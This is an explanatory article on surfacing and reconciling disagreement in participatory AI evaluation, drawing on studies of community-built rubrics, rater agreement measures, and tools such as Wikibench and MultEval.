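# Surfacing and Reconciling Disagreement in Participatory AI Evaluation

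## What an AI evaluation measures and where people can disagree about it

An AI evaluation judges how well an AI system does something, such as drawing a recognisable picture or giving safe medical advice. In a participatory evaluation, people who use the system or feel its effects help decide what the test measures or how to judge the outputs, but they do not always agree. In workshops for *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, by Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), blind and low-vision people in the UK disagreed about whether a guide cane with red reflective tape is a proper depiction. Their disagreement leaves open whether a test of image generators should reward the tape, penalise it or ignore it.

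Participation can mean very different things. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 papers describing their work as participatory AI and interviewed 12 of their authors. Most projects consulted people on particular details, while researchers made the main design decisions. Researchers therefore probably also decide how to handle disagreements among participants.

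### From an idea to a score

Evaluators cannot measure "cultural appropriateness" directly. Political scientists have long had the same problem with democracy, and Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, divided measurement into four levels. The background concept is the full range of meanings people attach to a term. The systematized concept is the specific formulation a researcher or group adopts, usually with an explicit definition. Indicators are the procedures that produce scores, which are the fourth level. Researchers also work back up the levels, revising an indicator or a definition when the scores look odd. For instance, definitions of democracy based on free elections could give high scores to Latin American countries where the army still controlled whole areas of policy, so some scholars added the condition that an elected government must actually have the power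 to rule.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, carried this scheme over to AI. They speak of measurement instruments where Adcock and Collier speak of indicators, and of measurements where the older paper has scores. Their main example is a test of how much a chatbot's output demeans social groups:

1. The background concept takes in every social group and every sense of "demeaning".
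2. To systematize it, the researchers choose some groups (say women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and a definition. They then list language patterns that they can observe, such as likening a group to an animal or a disease. The measure is the number of times these patterns occur.
3. To build the instrument, they decide who or what will do the counting. It could be linguists, members of the groups, paid crowdworkers or a trained classifier. Human counters need written guidelines and practice.
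4. They apply the instrument to a sample of outputs and get measurements.

At every step they should also ask whether the results mean what they are supposed to mean.

Because steps 2 and 3 are separate, people without technical training can take part. They could do little with a classifier's code, but they can read a list of patterns and notice that one is missing, such as calling people with disabilities "inspirational", an example from Wallach and colleagues. When researchers build the instrument without first writing a definition, somebody still makes the same choices, but other people can't see them. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotypes in language models, defined stereotypes only loosely, so the crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts as one.

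In *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*, Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026) also argue that close work with communities is slow and does not scale, but if communities spend their time on the definition, an automated instrument can then score any number of outputs. They acknowledge that participants in their own workshops tested and refined an existing definition and did not have full authority over it.

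The older and newer papers differ on whether disputes over a definition bear on validity, which matters for participation. Adcock and Collier imagine a critic who objects to a democracy index that gave Mexico 5 out of 10 before its long-dominant party lost power in 2000. The critic may think the index applies its own definition badly, or that the definition is wrong, but only the first complaint is about measurement validity in their sense. They want researchers to argue about definitions too, but separately. Wallach and colleagues instead include contestedness among the things a validity check should examine. On Adcock and Collier's narrower view, a test built entirely on one group's definition can be valid if it measures that definition well.

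A criterion is one requirement that an output must meet, such as "the cane must have white sections". A rubric is a list of criteria with a rule for combining the results into a verdict or score. Johnson and colleagues' guide cane rubric has seven criteria, and an image passes only if it meets all seven. This rule is a form of aggregation, which means combining many judgements into one. A majority vote among raters is another. Because an image generator can produce thousands of pictures a day, researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores outputs against stated criteria.

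To check whether such a judge (or the system under test) is right, they compare its answers with a ground truth, the answer they treat as correct. Most tests are designed as if there were exactly one. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. In 81.3% of them, at least part of the score came from exact matching, which marks an answer right only if it is identical to the stored one. Exact matching suits arithmetic, but it can't mark two different views of a cane as right, even when both are defensible.

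### What people disagree about

People can disagree about which criteria belong in a rubric, what a criterion means, and whether a given output meets it. Each kind of disagreement needs a different remedy, so it helps to know which kind is present.

The dispute over the red tape is about which criteria should apply. Two participants can both know what reflective tape is and see it in the picture, yet disagree on whether a proper guide cane may have it. Such disputes also arise beyond cultural objects. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed defined what they set out to measure, and they classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested. The contested definitions often came from tests of AI alignment, which had targets such as "harmlessness".

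Some disputes of this kind may have no end. The philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, compared two quarrels about a painting. People who argue over whether it is in oils agree on what "in oils" means and can check, but those who argue over whether it is a work of art disagree about how to use the term, and pointing this out does not stop them. He called a concept essentially contested if its proper use "inevitably involves endless disputes". Such a concept is used to praise an achievement that has several parts, which people can rank differently, and that can change unpredictably with circumstances. Each side also knows that others contest its use. Art, democracy and social justce were among his examples. Because this description also fits people who are merely confused and are using one word for two things, Gallie tested whether the rivals all look back to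 the same original model, and whether their rivalry plausibly helps to keep its achievement alive. He thought that the arguments on each side could be perfectly respectable even though none would settle the matter. "Cultural appropriateness" looks like a good candidate, because it is a term of praise for something with many parts, and members of one community can share a tradition while weighing its features differently.

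Disagreement over what a criterion means is easier to resolve. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) examines cases in which raters kept disagreeing on a criterion named "Mandatory Requirement". Often the criterion did not spell out what the experts had intended, so each rater filled the gap with their own rule. This was a more common cause than careless raters or a hopelessly subjective task. Rewriting the criterion can close such a gap, though researchers sometimes leave one open on purpose to learn how different people read the same words. A criterion is contested only if participants still disagree after they have understood what it says.

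The same paper describes another source of disagreement, which remains even when every criterion is clear. In its data, 64.7% of the covered items engaged two or more criteria, yet raters had to give each item a single label. Two people can agree on each criterion separately and still choose different labels, because nobody has given them an aggregation rule for weighing one criterion against another.

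People can disagree about whether an output meets a criterion even when the criterion is fixed. In HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics, physicians marked whether AI responses met each of 34 criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, although a typical case had only two physicians. The criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variation in whether a response passed, but at most 6.9% of the variation in whether the physicians disagreed. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the pass-or-fail variation, so a few unusually strict or lenient physicians were not the cause. Nearly all the remaining variation was specific to the individual case.

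Borgohain and Mariathas could explain only a little of that remainder. Physicians tended to agree on clearly good and clearly bad responses and to disagree on borderline ones. This finding is partly circular, because the measure of quality came from the same votes. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Better-written test cases should therefore reduce disagreement, but only slightly, because these gaps explained only about 3% of the variation. Because the criteria were fixed in advance, the data cannot show whether the physicians would have chosen them, or whether two who disagreed had interpreted a criterion differently or the response differently.

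Why people disagree is a separate question from what they disagree about. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the causes into the data (a blurred or ambiguous item), the task (unclear instructions) and the annotators (their backgrounds, preferences and mistakes). These causes can combine, as when an ambiguous sentence splits annotators along group lines because people with different experience interpret it differently. The paper also separates systematic variation from random variation. This distinction is more useful to an evaluator because it helps separate views worth recording, which the same people express consistently, from errors such as lapses of attention.

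In practice these disputes also overlap, since people often find out what their criteria are by applying them. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) reports that developers kept revising their criteria as they graded a language model's outputs, a pattern it calls criteria drift. Looking closely at outputs helped them revise. An argument about one picture can therefore become an argument about the rubric. This is a reason to avoid plans that collect participants' criteria once, at the start, and never show them the results of applying those criteria.

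### Putting a number on agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which raters give the same answer. It flatters them, because people who guess will also match quite often. An agreement coefficient corrects for this by showing how far raters agree beyond what chance would produce. A common one is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

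Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through an example in which two observers, Meg and Owen, each mark ten items 0 or 1. They match on six items, so the observed disagreement is 4 out of 10, or 0.40. Their twenty marks include fourteen 0s and six 1s, so two marks drawn at random would differ with probability (2 × 14 × 6) ÷ (20 × 19), which is about 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40 ÷ 0.442, or 0.095, which means that their 60 per cent agreement is barely better than chance. If the twenty marks had been ten 0s and ten 1s, with the same six matches, alpha would have been 0.24, because chance alone would have produced more disagreement.

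For numerical ratings, a version of alpha squares the gap between two scores, so 2 against 3 counts for much less than 1 against 4. In Krippendorff's example with four observers, alpha is 0.743 if the ratings are treated as unordered categories and 0.849 if they are treated as points on a scale. The intraclass correlation, the usual counterpart for numbers, is the share of all the variation in a set of ratings that comes from one source. When the source is the items, a value near 1 means that raters score each item almost alike. Researchers can also calculate it for other sources, as with the 2.4% for physicians in HealthBench.

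These coefficients also indicate how much confidence a finding deserves. Bean and colleagues had 46 of the papers they studied reviewed twice, and the reviewers showed moderate agreement, averaging 0.524 on a related coefficient across 30 questions. Other experts would not have made all the same judgements behind the count of contested definitions.

A coefficient such as alpha cannot distinguish one kind of disagreement from another. Suppose ten participants judge a set of pictures that all show taped canes. Alpha will be near zero if five participants accept every picture and the other five reject every picture, but also if all ten are guessing.

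### What an evaluator can do with a disagreement

An evaluator who learns that participants disagree about the tape has four options. She can drop the tape criterion from the rubric. She can aggregate the participants' judgments by taking a vote or averaging ratings. She can try to reconcile the participants. Or she can score each image against more than one ground truth, for instance once by the standard of those who accept the tape and once by the standard of those who do not.

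Reconciling means working through a disagreement until the group can accept one criterion, definition or verdict. It may fail, and any disagreement that remains is residual. Aggregation does not require anyone to work through the disagreement. This difference reflects an old division in political theory. Social choice theory, as Delgado and colleagues describe it, combines people's preferences mathematically, often over options that experts have drawn up beforehand. Theorists of deliberation objected that people learn and change their minds when they discuss a question, which a count of their initial positions cannot capture.

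Johnson and colleagues dropped the tape. They acknowledge that leaving out contested criteria risks reproducing hegemonic views, meaning a dominant group's views that pass as neutral or common, and they name discussion and multiple ground truths as alternatives for later work. Their workshops did surface the disagreement. Surfacing means making a disagreement visible and recording who holds which view and why. It does not commit the evaluator to any of the four options, but without it she cannot make an informed choice among them, and a majority vote over unexamined labels will settle disputes without anyone knowing they existed.

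Participants' reasons matter as much as the vote count. Suppose seven participants accept the taped cane and three reject it. One of the three takes "tape" to mean a decorative stripe. Another is working from a text description and cannot tell whether the red band is tape. The third knows what the picture shows and thinks it misrepresents the canes that blind people use. The three votes look identical, but a clearer question would remove the first objection and a better description would remove the second. Only the third is an objection to the criterion itself.

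## How workshops and shared tools bring out disagreement over criteria

To find out why people vote differently on a taped cane, an evaluator can first ask each participant to judge some examples alone, including boundary cases where the criterion gives no obvious answer. Participants record a reason for each verdict before they compare their answers.

Nguyen and colleagues found in four pilots, each with three or four people, that the order of tasks matters. Participants' answers reflected their own views when they sorted examples first. When they saw a finished definition first, the later tasks felt like a comprehension test and they worried about being correct. For *MultEval*, Chiang, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people who had evaluated language model systems in teams. Two of the subject experts among them similarly wanted time to think alone before talking to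 the group.

The wording of the questions matters too. In one pilot, participants had to judge whether each other's examples counted as erasure. They said this "felt bad", and asking "Is this erasure?" tended to stall the conversation. Nguyen and colleagues stopped the peer judging and asked when, for whom and under what conditions an example might count. This is a better question for contested criteria because a yes or no answer doesn't show which conditions people disagree about.

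Boundary cases also need context. Pilot participants found template sentences such as "Don't let any [social group] in!" unrealistic. They wanted to know who was speaking, to whom, and with how much power. Without these details, two people may seem to disagree only because they are imagining different situations.

### Stress-testing a definition of "erasure"

The main workshops tested a definition of erasure that Emily Corvi and colleagues had published in 2025. Erasure is one of the ways AI outputs can harm how people see social groups. Roughly, speech causes erasure when it disempowers a group by treating people as more alike than they are, and so entrenches a harmful social hierarchy. Corvi and colleagues' taxonomy has 12 patterns. Six "equalizing" patterns deny that a group has its own needs or history, for example by playing down past persecution. Six "homogenizing" patterns lump groups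 together, deny that a group exists or shut it out.

Nguyen and colleagues ran six two-hour workshops in New York with 23 participants in total. There were six activities:

1. Participants described experiences similar to a few examples, before anyone used the word "erasure".
2. They proposed their own definitions.
3. They wrote their own examples.
4. They sorted 40 short utterances into erasure, harmful but not erasure, and not harmful, and then discussed their reasons.
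5. They read and annotated a one-page version of the taxonomy.
6. They discussed longer scenarios, such as a travel app that guesses a user's ethnicity from their name.

Participants largely accepted the core of the definition but questioned its boundaries. On the sorting sheet, they often marked "No one has held a white man back" as harmful but not erasure, because they doubted that a dominant group could be a target of erasure. The definition refers to harmful hierarchies without specifying which ones qualify, so it could not settle the question. Another item, "What have rich people contributed to the world anyway?", led one participant to ask who can do the erasing, since the speaker was obviously not rich. An AI system has no such social position, and the workshops left open whether a measurement should take the speaker into account.

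The taxonomy handout led to a dispute about exclusion, which it lists as a form of erasure. Participants compared two women-only events. The one on the sorting sheet was simply limited to women, while the one in the handout told trans women to make their own spaces. Participants counted only the second as erasure, because it implied that trans women are not women.

Participants also described kinds of erasure that the definition missed. In one scenario, a story generator wrote only heterosexual romances. A participant said this would be erasure if it still happened after 100 prompts, although no single story would qualify. The definition covers individual utterances, so it misses such patterns. In the opening round, where participants shared personal experiences, they raised the related idea that erasure can mean controlling a story by leaving things out. Nguyen and colleagues do not tie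 the other two gaps to a particular activity. One was failing to credit a culture for its work, as when sellers present mahjong to white buyers as a new invention. The other was using labels such as "anti-vaxxer" to dismiss people without hearing them.

Nguyen and colleagues propose a new pattern for uncredited cultural contributions and suggest that the definition could also cover patterns across many outputs. They add that an instrument might score erasure of marginalised groups more severely. They did not write a revised definition, and the questions about speakers and dismissive labels remain open. They also did not build an instrument from these suggestions, so nobody knows whether the changes would make measurements more valid.

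The study also reports more about how participants differed from the definition than about how they differed from each other. It gives no count of how they sorted any of the 40 utterances, so readers cannot tell whether the verdict on the women-only event was unanimous. Participants disagreed most clearly in the scenarios. One wanted AI systems to follow professional ethics, while another wanted neutral tools that avoid moral positions. A third argued that neutrality is itself political, because systems condemn historical genocides but use neutral language about ongoing conflicts.

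Some of the agreement with the definition is also weak evidence. Participants gave no examples of six of the 12 patterns, but accepted all six as erasure after seeing them on the handout. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that people who see a finished definition tend to say it looks reasonable. Three of the six concern exclusion, which participants later questioned.

### Keeping individual labels beside a shared one

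Disagreements in a workshop may end up recorded only in the researchers' transcripts. Kuo, Kim and colleagues (2024) built Wikibench, a tool that keeps disagreements with the data. Wikipedia volunteers called patrollers check recent edits, and AI tools help them find damaging ones. Patrollers can use Wikibench to build the dataset that tests those tools. Each patroller labels an edit as damaging or not, and as made in good or bad faith. They can also mark their confidence as low and add a note.

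Wikibench stores these individual labels beside a primary label, which should reflect the group's consensus. The first person's label becomes the primary label, and anyone can then change it or start a discussion. The software does not take a majority vote because, under Wikipedia's norms, polls are no substitute for discussion.

In a one-week study, 12 Wikipedians built a set of 757 edits. Only the edits labeled by at least two people, just over half of the set, could show disagreement. When labels conflicted, low confidence marks suggested that the edit was probably ambiguous, while high marks suggested that people more likely had a real difference of view. For example, participants confidently disagreed about an edit that divided a link in two. Some said it broke Wikipedia's style guidelines, while others said it made the text easier to read and that the guideline was not strictly binding.

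One early dispute led participants to rewrite the criterion. Two participants gave opposite labels to an edit that added links to an article already full of them. A third thought the extra links damaged the article by making it harder to read. A fourth agreed that there were too many links but did not call that damage. Their disagreement was about the word "damaging", which the researchers had barely defined. Under the participants' new definition, labellers compare the article before and after the edit, ignore what else the editor could have improved, and count an edit that makes no difference as not damaging. Participants in the erasure workshops made suggestions for their definition but did not get as far as rewriting it.

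Wikibench only sometimes keeps first judgements private. Patrollers who label an edit during their normal checks learn afterwards whether they differ from the primary label. Those who open an edit already in the dataset can see everyone's labels and usernames before adding their own. One participant worried that the "small guys" would follow the "big guys". Because participants added many labels this second way, the dataset probably understates how much they would have disagreed if they had labelled independently.

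Kuo and colleagues then used the volunteers' labels in the dataset to compare two AI tools that detect damaging edits. The older tool had a 0.84 chance of ranking a damaging edit above a harmless one, and its intended replacement had a 0.79 chance. The developers had found the replacement better, but they had tested against records of which edits other editors had undone, and editors can undo an edit for reasons other than damage. Kuo and colleagues' comparison used only the primary labels, so it did not take into account the disagreements that Wikibench had stored.

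### Telling an unclear case from a real difference

Wikibench relies on people to report their own confidence, which Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, say people are generally bad at. They asked raters for a range instead of a single score. Someone judging how toxic a comment is, for example, marks the lowest and the highest rating they would accept. The average width of the ranges measures ambiguity. Disagreement depends on how much the ranges overlap, after a correction for width, because wide ranges often overlap by chance. On a scale from 0 to 1, the formula for two raters is:

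agreement = share of one rater's range that the other's covers − width of the other's range

The disagreement score is the agreement score with its sign reversed, averaged over the raters. Suppose one rater accepts 0.1 to 0.3 and another accepts 0.7 to 0.9. Both are fairly sure, but their ranges do not overlap, so agreement is 0 − 0.2 and disagreement is 0.2. If the ranges are instead 0.2 to 0.8 and 0.3 to 0.9, the raters are unsure but compatible. Each range covers about 83% of the other, so agreement is 0.83 − 0.6 and disagreement is about −0.23.

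The formula can understate disagreement over contested criteria. If two raters at opposite ends of the scale each give a range only 0.02 wide, their disagreement score is 0.02, so the most firmly opposed raters can rank below more hesitant ones.

Chen and Zhang tried to resolve ambiguity by adding context, such as the comment that a toxic-sounding reply was answering. To resolve disagreement, they had small groups discuss the item and write a guideline, which they then gave to new raters. They tested both methods on 50 online comments and on 50 pairs of words that raters judged for similarity.

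In the most ambiguous tenth of items, context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. In the tenth with the most disagreement, guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments. Each tenth was only five of 50 items, and items chosen for extreme scores tend to score less extremely the next time. But guidelines made no significant difference on the most ambiguous items, and neither did context on the items with the most disagreement, so that tendency is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

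Across all items, the guidelines had no significant effect. Context reduced ambiguity, but average disagreement rose slightly, though not significantly at the level Chen and Zhang had set. They suggest that once raters understood a comment's setting, they may have found that they had different ideas of toxicity. In a simulation that gave each remedy only to the items that seemed to need it, average ambiguity and disagreement both fell, but again not significantly. It therefore seems sensible to look for the cause of a disagreement before choosing a remedy, although the benefit is unproven.

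Disagreement scores can fall without anyone changing their mind. One guideline read, "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic." New raters who follow it will score such comments the same way even if they object to it, so their objections no longer appear in the scores.

### Writing criteria together in MultEval

MultEval lets a team argue about the criteria themselves, whereas Wikibench and Judgment Sieve start from labels on individual items. The system grew out of the ten interviews by Chiang and colleagues. In the teams they heard about, subject experts knew what a good answer looked like, but developers controlled the software. In one team, the experts showed developers what they wanted by correcting a bad answer and giving them both versions. The developers then had to guess the rule behind the correction, often without knowing the expert's reasons.

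In MultEval, a team shares a rubric, a set of sample outputs and an LLM judge. Changes go through a proposal loop:

1. A user copies a criterion into a private sandbox, rewords it and runs the judge again to see which verdicts change.
2. The user submits the new wording as a proposal and can attach a comment and the examples that prompted it.
3. Colleagues vote, comment or test the proposal in their own sandboxes. They can also submit a different version.
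4. An administrator accepts or rejects it.

The attached examples are especially useful because colleagues can see what a change does as well as how it reads. The sandbox also lets people without technical training try an idea before sharing it.

MultEval can also reorder the outputs so that users see dissimilar ones first. It represents each output's content as a list of numbers, then repeatedly picks an output whose numbers differ greatly from those of the outputs already chosen. Chiang and colleagues expect this variety to bring out differing interpretations sooner, but they did not test this. Variety may not help, because very different outputs may all be easy to judge, and an output that a team disagrees about may resemble many others. Wikibench can sort edits by how much people disagree about them, but only after several people have labelled them.

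Chiang and colleagues tried MultEval in a 90-minute online session with four teaching experts from one university. The experts had to write criteria for a chatbot that advises instructors, using 26 sample answers. Each expert spent ten minutes drafting criteria alone. The group then had half an hour with the tool, but first chose to compare their lists over a video call, remove duplicates and agree on common terms.

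By the time the experts entered proposals, they had little left to dispute, and the administrator accepted the proposals without review. They had a few minor disagreements, such as whether the names of criteria should be uniform or descriptive, which they dropped because they thought it would hardly affect the results. Several features went unused, but the experts found the group work productive. One guessed that a person working alone would have written two or three criteria instead of seven.

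Chiang and colleagues call this a best case for collaboration because the four had similar training and professional values. That makes it a poor test of whether MultEval brings out disagreement, since there was so little to find. The group also merged its criteria on a call, outside the tool, so MultEval's history would not show whether anyone gave up a criterion or accepted a different wording.

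### Five sources of disagreement

MultEval also suggests why a proposal differs from the original criterion. Its five categories come from Briggs, Kolfschoten and de Vreede (2005), in *Toward a Theoretical Model of Consensus Building*. They define consensus as the degree to which people are willing to commit to a proposal. In their theory, this depends on what people think the proposal will lead to and on whether that outcome would serve their own goals. People can differ on either point. Suppose a team is discussing the criterion "answers should be brief" for the teaching chatbot:

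| Source | Example | What discussion could do |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | One person takes "brief" to mean under 100 words, another to mean without digressions. | Agree on a definition. |
| Mental model | Both want short, useful answers, but one expects the LLM judge to pass short answers that are useless. | Compare assumptions or test the criterion. |
| Information | Only one person knows that instructors read the answers between classes. | Share the facts and check them. |
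| Goals | One person wants to save instructors time, while another wants to make them rethink their teaching. | Look for a criterion that serves both goals. |
| Taste | One person simply likes short answers. | Find a compromise. |

Discussion can probably resolve many differences of meaning, mental model and information, because people can define a word, test a belief or share a fact. Differences of goals and taste can remain after everyone understands the criterion, so they are more likely to leave it contested. But different goals do not always conflict. Briggs and colleagues note that a car designer who wants acclaim and a machinist who wants financial security can happily agree to build the same car. They also warn that any of their remedies can fail, as sharing information does when people do not trust its source.

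Even a difference of meaning can be hard to resolve. The Wikipedians could settle on a definition of "damaging" because they mainly needed a workable rule. But when a concept is essentially contested in Gallie's sense, people disagree about what the word should mean. If participants are arguing about whether a dominant group can suffer erasure, offering them a definition will not settle the argument.

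Briggs and colleagues used the category of taste for plain preferences, such as bright or muted colours on packaging, but Chiang and colleagues adapted it in MultEval to mean differing value priorities. If a blind participant objects that a taped cane misrepresents the canes blind people use, MultEval might well label this a difference of taste. Compromise is a reasonable way to settle a dispute about colours, but it may be the wrong way to handle this objection.

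### Can anyone tell the sources apart?

In MultEval, a language model suggests the category and the user can change it. The model is instructed to choose only the first category that applies, in the order meaning, mental model, information, goals, taste, and to treat small changes in wording as more likely to reflect differences of meaning. However, changing a single word, such as "may" to "must", can reflect a serious conflict of values.

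Chiang and colleagues tested the categories on 40 proposed changes to criteria for a mental health chatbot, all of which a language model had written. Two of the researchers independently marked which categories applied to each proposal. Before they discussed their answers, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48 for meaning, 0.41 for goals, 0.07 for mental models, 0.05 for information and −0.09 for taste.

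An alpha of 0.48 means that the two researchers disagreed about half as often as they would have by chance. For mental models, information and taste, their agreement was about the same as chance or slightly worse. This could partly be because some categories were rare, though the paper does not report how often each came up. If each researcher had marked taste on two of the 40 proposals, but never on the same one, they would have agreed on 36 proposals, or 90%, yet alpha would be about −0.04. Even then, the label would be of little use, because the researchers would not have agreed on a single case of taste.

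The researchers then discussed every difference until they agreed, clarified their definitions and used the agreed answers as the ground truth for evaluating a language model. When the model was given full definitions and worked examples, its alpha against those answers was 0.605 for information, 0.540 for mental models, 0.280 for taste, 0.263 for goals and 0.225 for meaning.

Chiang and colleagues consider this a positive validation. They point out that the model did better with definitions than with category names alone, which is true for all five categories. Adding examples improved the results for four categories, though barely for "information", and worsened them for "meaning". They also say that people and the model found the same categories difficult, but their figures show nearly the opposite. The researchers agreed most on "meaning" and "goals", where the model did worst. The two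 sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because the researchers' scores date from before they clarified the definitions. Chiang and colleagues report no second round in which people applied the clearer definitions independently.

These results are good enough to start a conversation about why people disagree, which is the use Chiang and colleagues describe. They are too weak for counting how many of a team's disputes are about values, or for deciding automatically which disputes to discuss and which to score against more than one ground truth. A real team can also ask people to explain their proposals, which gives the best evidence about a disagreement. The test lacked this evidence because no real person had made the proposals.

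### Who and what elicitation misses

These methods can only record the views of people who take part. The erasure workshops drew mostly New Yorkers aged 25 to 34, and the group leaned liberal. A more conservative group might have sorted the utterance welcoming the end of affirmative action differently. All 12 Wikibench participants had experience patrolling other people's edits, and the study did not try to recruit newcomers whose edits patrollers often undo. MultEval can instruct its LLM judge to take the perspective of another role in the project. Chiang and colleagues intend this as a reminder to consult real people, and it covers only roles the team has already thought of.

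Some people take part but keep their views to themselves. One of the teaching experts did not want to be the administrator because she worried she had not fully understood the task, and people with such worries may also hesitate to object to a criterion. Votes reveal little about these doubts because, as Chiang and colleagues note, a "like" in MultEval may mean agreement or only that someone has seen the proposal. Private worksheets can help, but only if researchers analyse them. Nguyen and colleagues worked from transcripts of the workshops, so the view of a participant who marked an utterance as erasure but said nothing may be missing from their findings.

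Researchers usually also choose the outputs that people judge. The teaching experts saw answers that all came from one model given the same instructions. Participants in STELA, another project on community norms, reviewed pre-selected chatbot outputs. The Wikipedians chose which edits to judge, but mostly picked ones they came across on patrol, and they noticed that damaging edits were heavily over-represented. They also removed edits that administrators had hidden from public view, because they wanted the whole dataset to be open.

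The choice of examples can determine which criteria people think of. In the erasure workshops, the complaint about endless heterosexual romances came up because the researchers had written a scenario with a series of stories. The 40 separate utterances on the sorting sheet could not have shown that pattern.

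## What happens when contested criteria are left out

The guide cane rubric comes from a study in which Johnson and colleagues worked with three communities to turn people's knowledge of objects from their own culture into rubrics that an LLM judge could apply. The 27 participants were ten blind or low-vision people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. The UK participants discussed guide canes and braille notetakers, which are electronic devices for reading and writing braille. Those from Tamil Nadu discussed the Pallanguzhi, a board game with rows of pits, and the Mridangam, a drum. Those from Kerala discussed the Kasavu saree, a white garment with a gold border, and the Chundan Vallam, a long racing boat.

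### How the researchers built the rubrics

The paper describes hour-long online workshops, though its appendix gives 45 to 90 minutes for the UK and two hours for India. Participants considered 10 or 16 images of each object, with spoken descriptions for those who could not see them. They said whether each image could represent the object to the public, and why. Then they listed the features that mattered most.

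The researchers turned these comments into criteria, leaving out any that participants strongly disagreed about or consistently called less essential. This left 5 to 10 criteria per object, 48 in all. As with the cane, an image counts as culturally appropriate only if it meets every criterion.

The paper names only one contested criterion that was excluded, red tape on canes. It doesn't list the others or give a cut-off for how much disagreement was too much. An appendix helps explain the dispute. The researchers learned in the workshops that a red band often signals that the cane's user is deafblind, so a picture of a taped cane can be accurate for one cane user and misleading for another.

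The seven UK participants who discussed canes did so in separate workshops, each with a partner they had chosen, and the researchers compared their answers afterwards. In India, groups of four or five met together and could try to reach a consensus. So the tape is contested only in the sense that the UK participants gave different answers in separate calls, and nobody knows whether they would still have disagreed after discussing it with each other.

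### How well the rubrics matched people's judgements

Participants disagreed with each other about 33% of the workshop images, ranging from 13% for the racing boat to 63% for the board game. To check the rubrics, the researchers applied them to the same images. The results matched the majority's verdicts on more than 80% of images for every object.

Johnson and colleagues point out that this test is partly circular, since the rubrics came from the same judgements. The match is also weaker evidence for objects that the image generators drew badly. All 16 drum images failed the drum rubric, while the majority accepted two of them. That is 88% agreement, but rejecting every drum without looking would have given the same result.

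For five of the six objects, fewer images passed the rubric than the majority had accepted. Even a rubric made only of agreed criteria can be stricter than the people whose criteria it uses, because an image that fails one criterion fails the rubric. The researchers also counted "needs improvement" as acceptance in the Indian workshops, which raised the majority's figures there. The exception was the cane, for which three of ten images passed the rubric and the majority accepted two. A missing tape criterion could have caused the difference, but it is only one image, and the paper does not identify it.

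The researchers then applied the rubrics to 300 new images from five generators. A human annotator found that 40% of the canes passed, 18% of the board games, and 12% or fewer of the other objects, including none of the racing boats. The generators and the judge, GPT-4o, date from 2023 to 2025, so these scores are out of date. How the researchers chose the criteria still matters, because a newer judge would apply whatever rubric it received.

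### What a missing criterion does to the score

When an image must meet every criterion to pass, removing a criterion can never lower the pass rate, because every image that passed before still passes and some that failed may now pass.

Suppose a generator produces 100 pictures of canes. Forty meet all the agreed criteria, and 15 of those 40 show red tape. If the rubric forbids tape, the score is 25%. If it leaves tape out, the score is 40%. A second generator has 35 pictures that meet the agreed criteria, and only three of them show tape. The choice of criterion now decides which generator looks better:

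| Rule on red tape | First generator | Second generator |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 40% | 35% |
| Forbidden | 25% | 32% |
| Required | 15% | 3% |

Dropping the criterion produces the rubric in the first row, which gives the same scores as one written by someone who thinks tape is irrelevant. This favors people who would neither forbid nor require tape over people who want to do either. The evaluator may mean only that the rubric does not measure tape, but a reader who sees "40% culturally appropriate" will probably not take it that way. A developer who trains a generator to raise the score will have no reason to care about tape.

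If the score is instead the share of criteria that an image meets, dropping a contested criterion can raise or lower it. An image of a cane that meets six of the seven agreed criteria scores 86%. With an eighth, contested criterion about tape, it would score 88% if it met that criterion and 75% if it did not. Leaving the criterion out still gives the people who would not require anything about tape what they want, but it no longer always raises the score.

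The same dispute can also come up again when someone applies another criterion. The cane rubric forbids "decorative striped patterns", and some of the canes in the workshops had wide bands of red tape arranged like stripes. Whoever applies the rubric has to decide whether those bands are decorative. When a second researcher, who had not met the participants, applied the rubric to the 50 new images, the two annotators agreed on only 64% of them, the lowest rate for any object. They often differed over whether a pattern was "too decorative". The paper doesn't report how many of these cases involved tape.

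### Who can block a criterion

Evaluators who drop contested criteria need some threshold for agreement, even if they never write it down. Suppose they keep a criterion only if at least 80% of participants support it. In a group of ten, a criterion then needs eight supporters, so three people can block one by objecting but can't add one that the other seven don't care about.

Whether this power to block helps a minority depends on what the criterion would do. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, warns against measures of public space that treat the presence of marginalised people as a danger. If seven of ten residents wanted such a criterion for a "safe" street, the other three could block it under the 80% rule but not under a simple majority vote. But if three deafblind participants wanted pictures of deafblind people to show a red-banded cane, and the other seven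 saw no need for it, both rules would exclude the criterion the minority wanted.

A high threshold protects people from other people's requirements but does not help them establish their own. It works well when the main danger is adopting a bad criterion, but poorly when the danger is that nobody checks for something a few people need.

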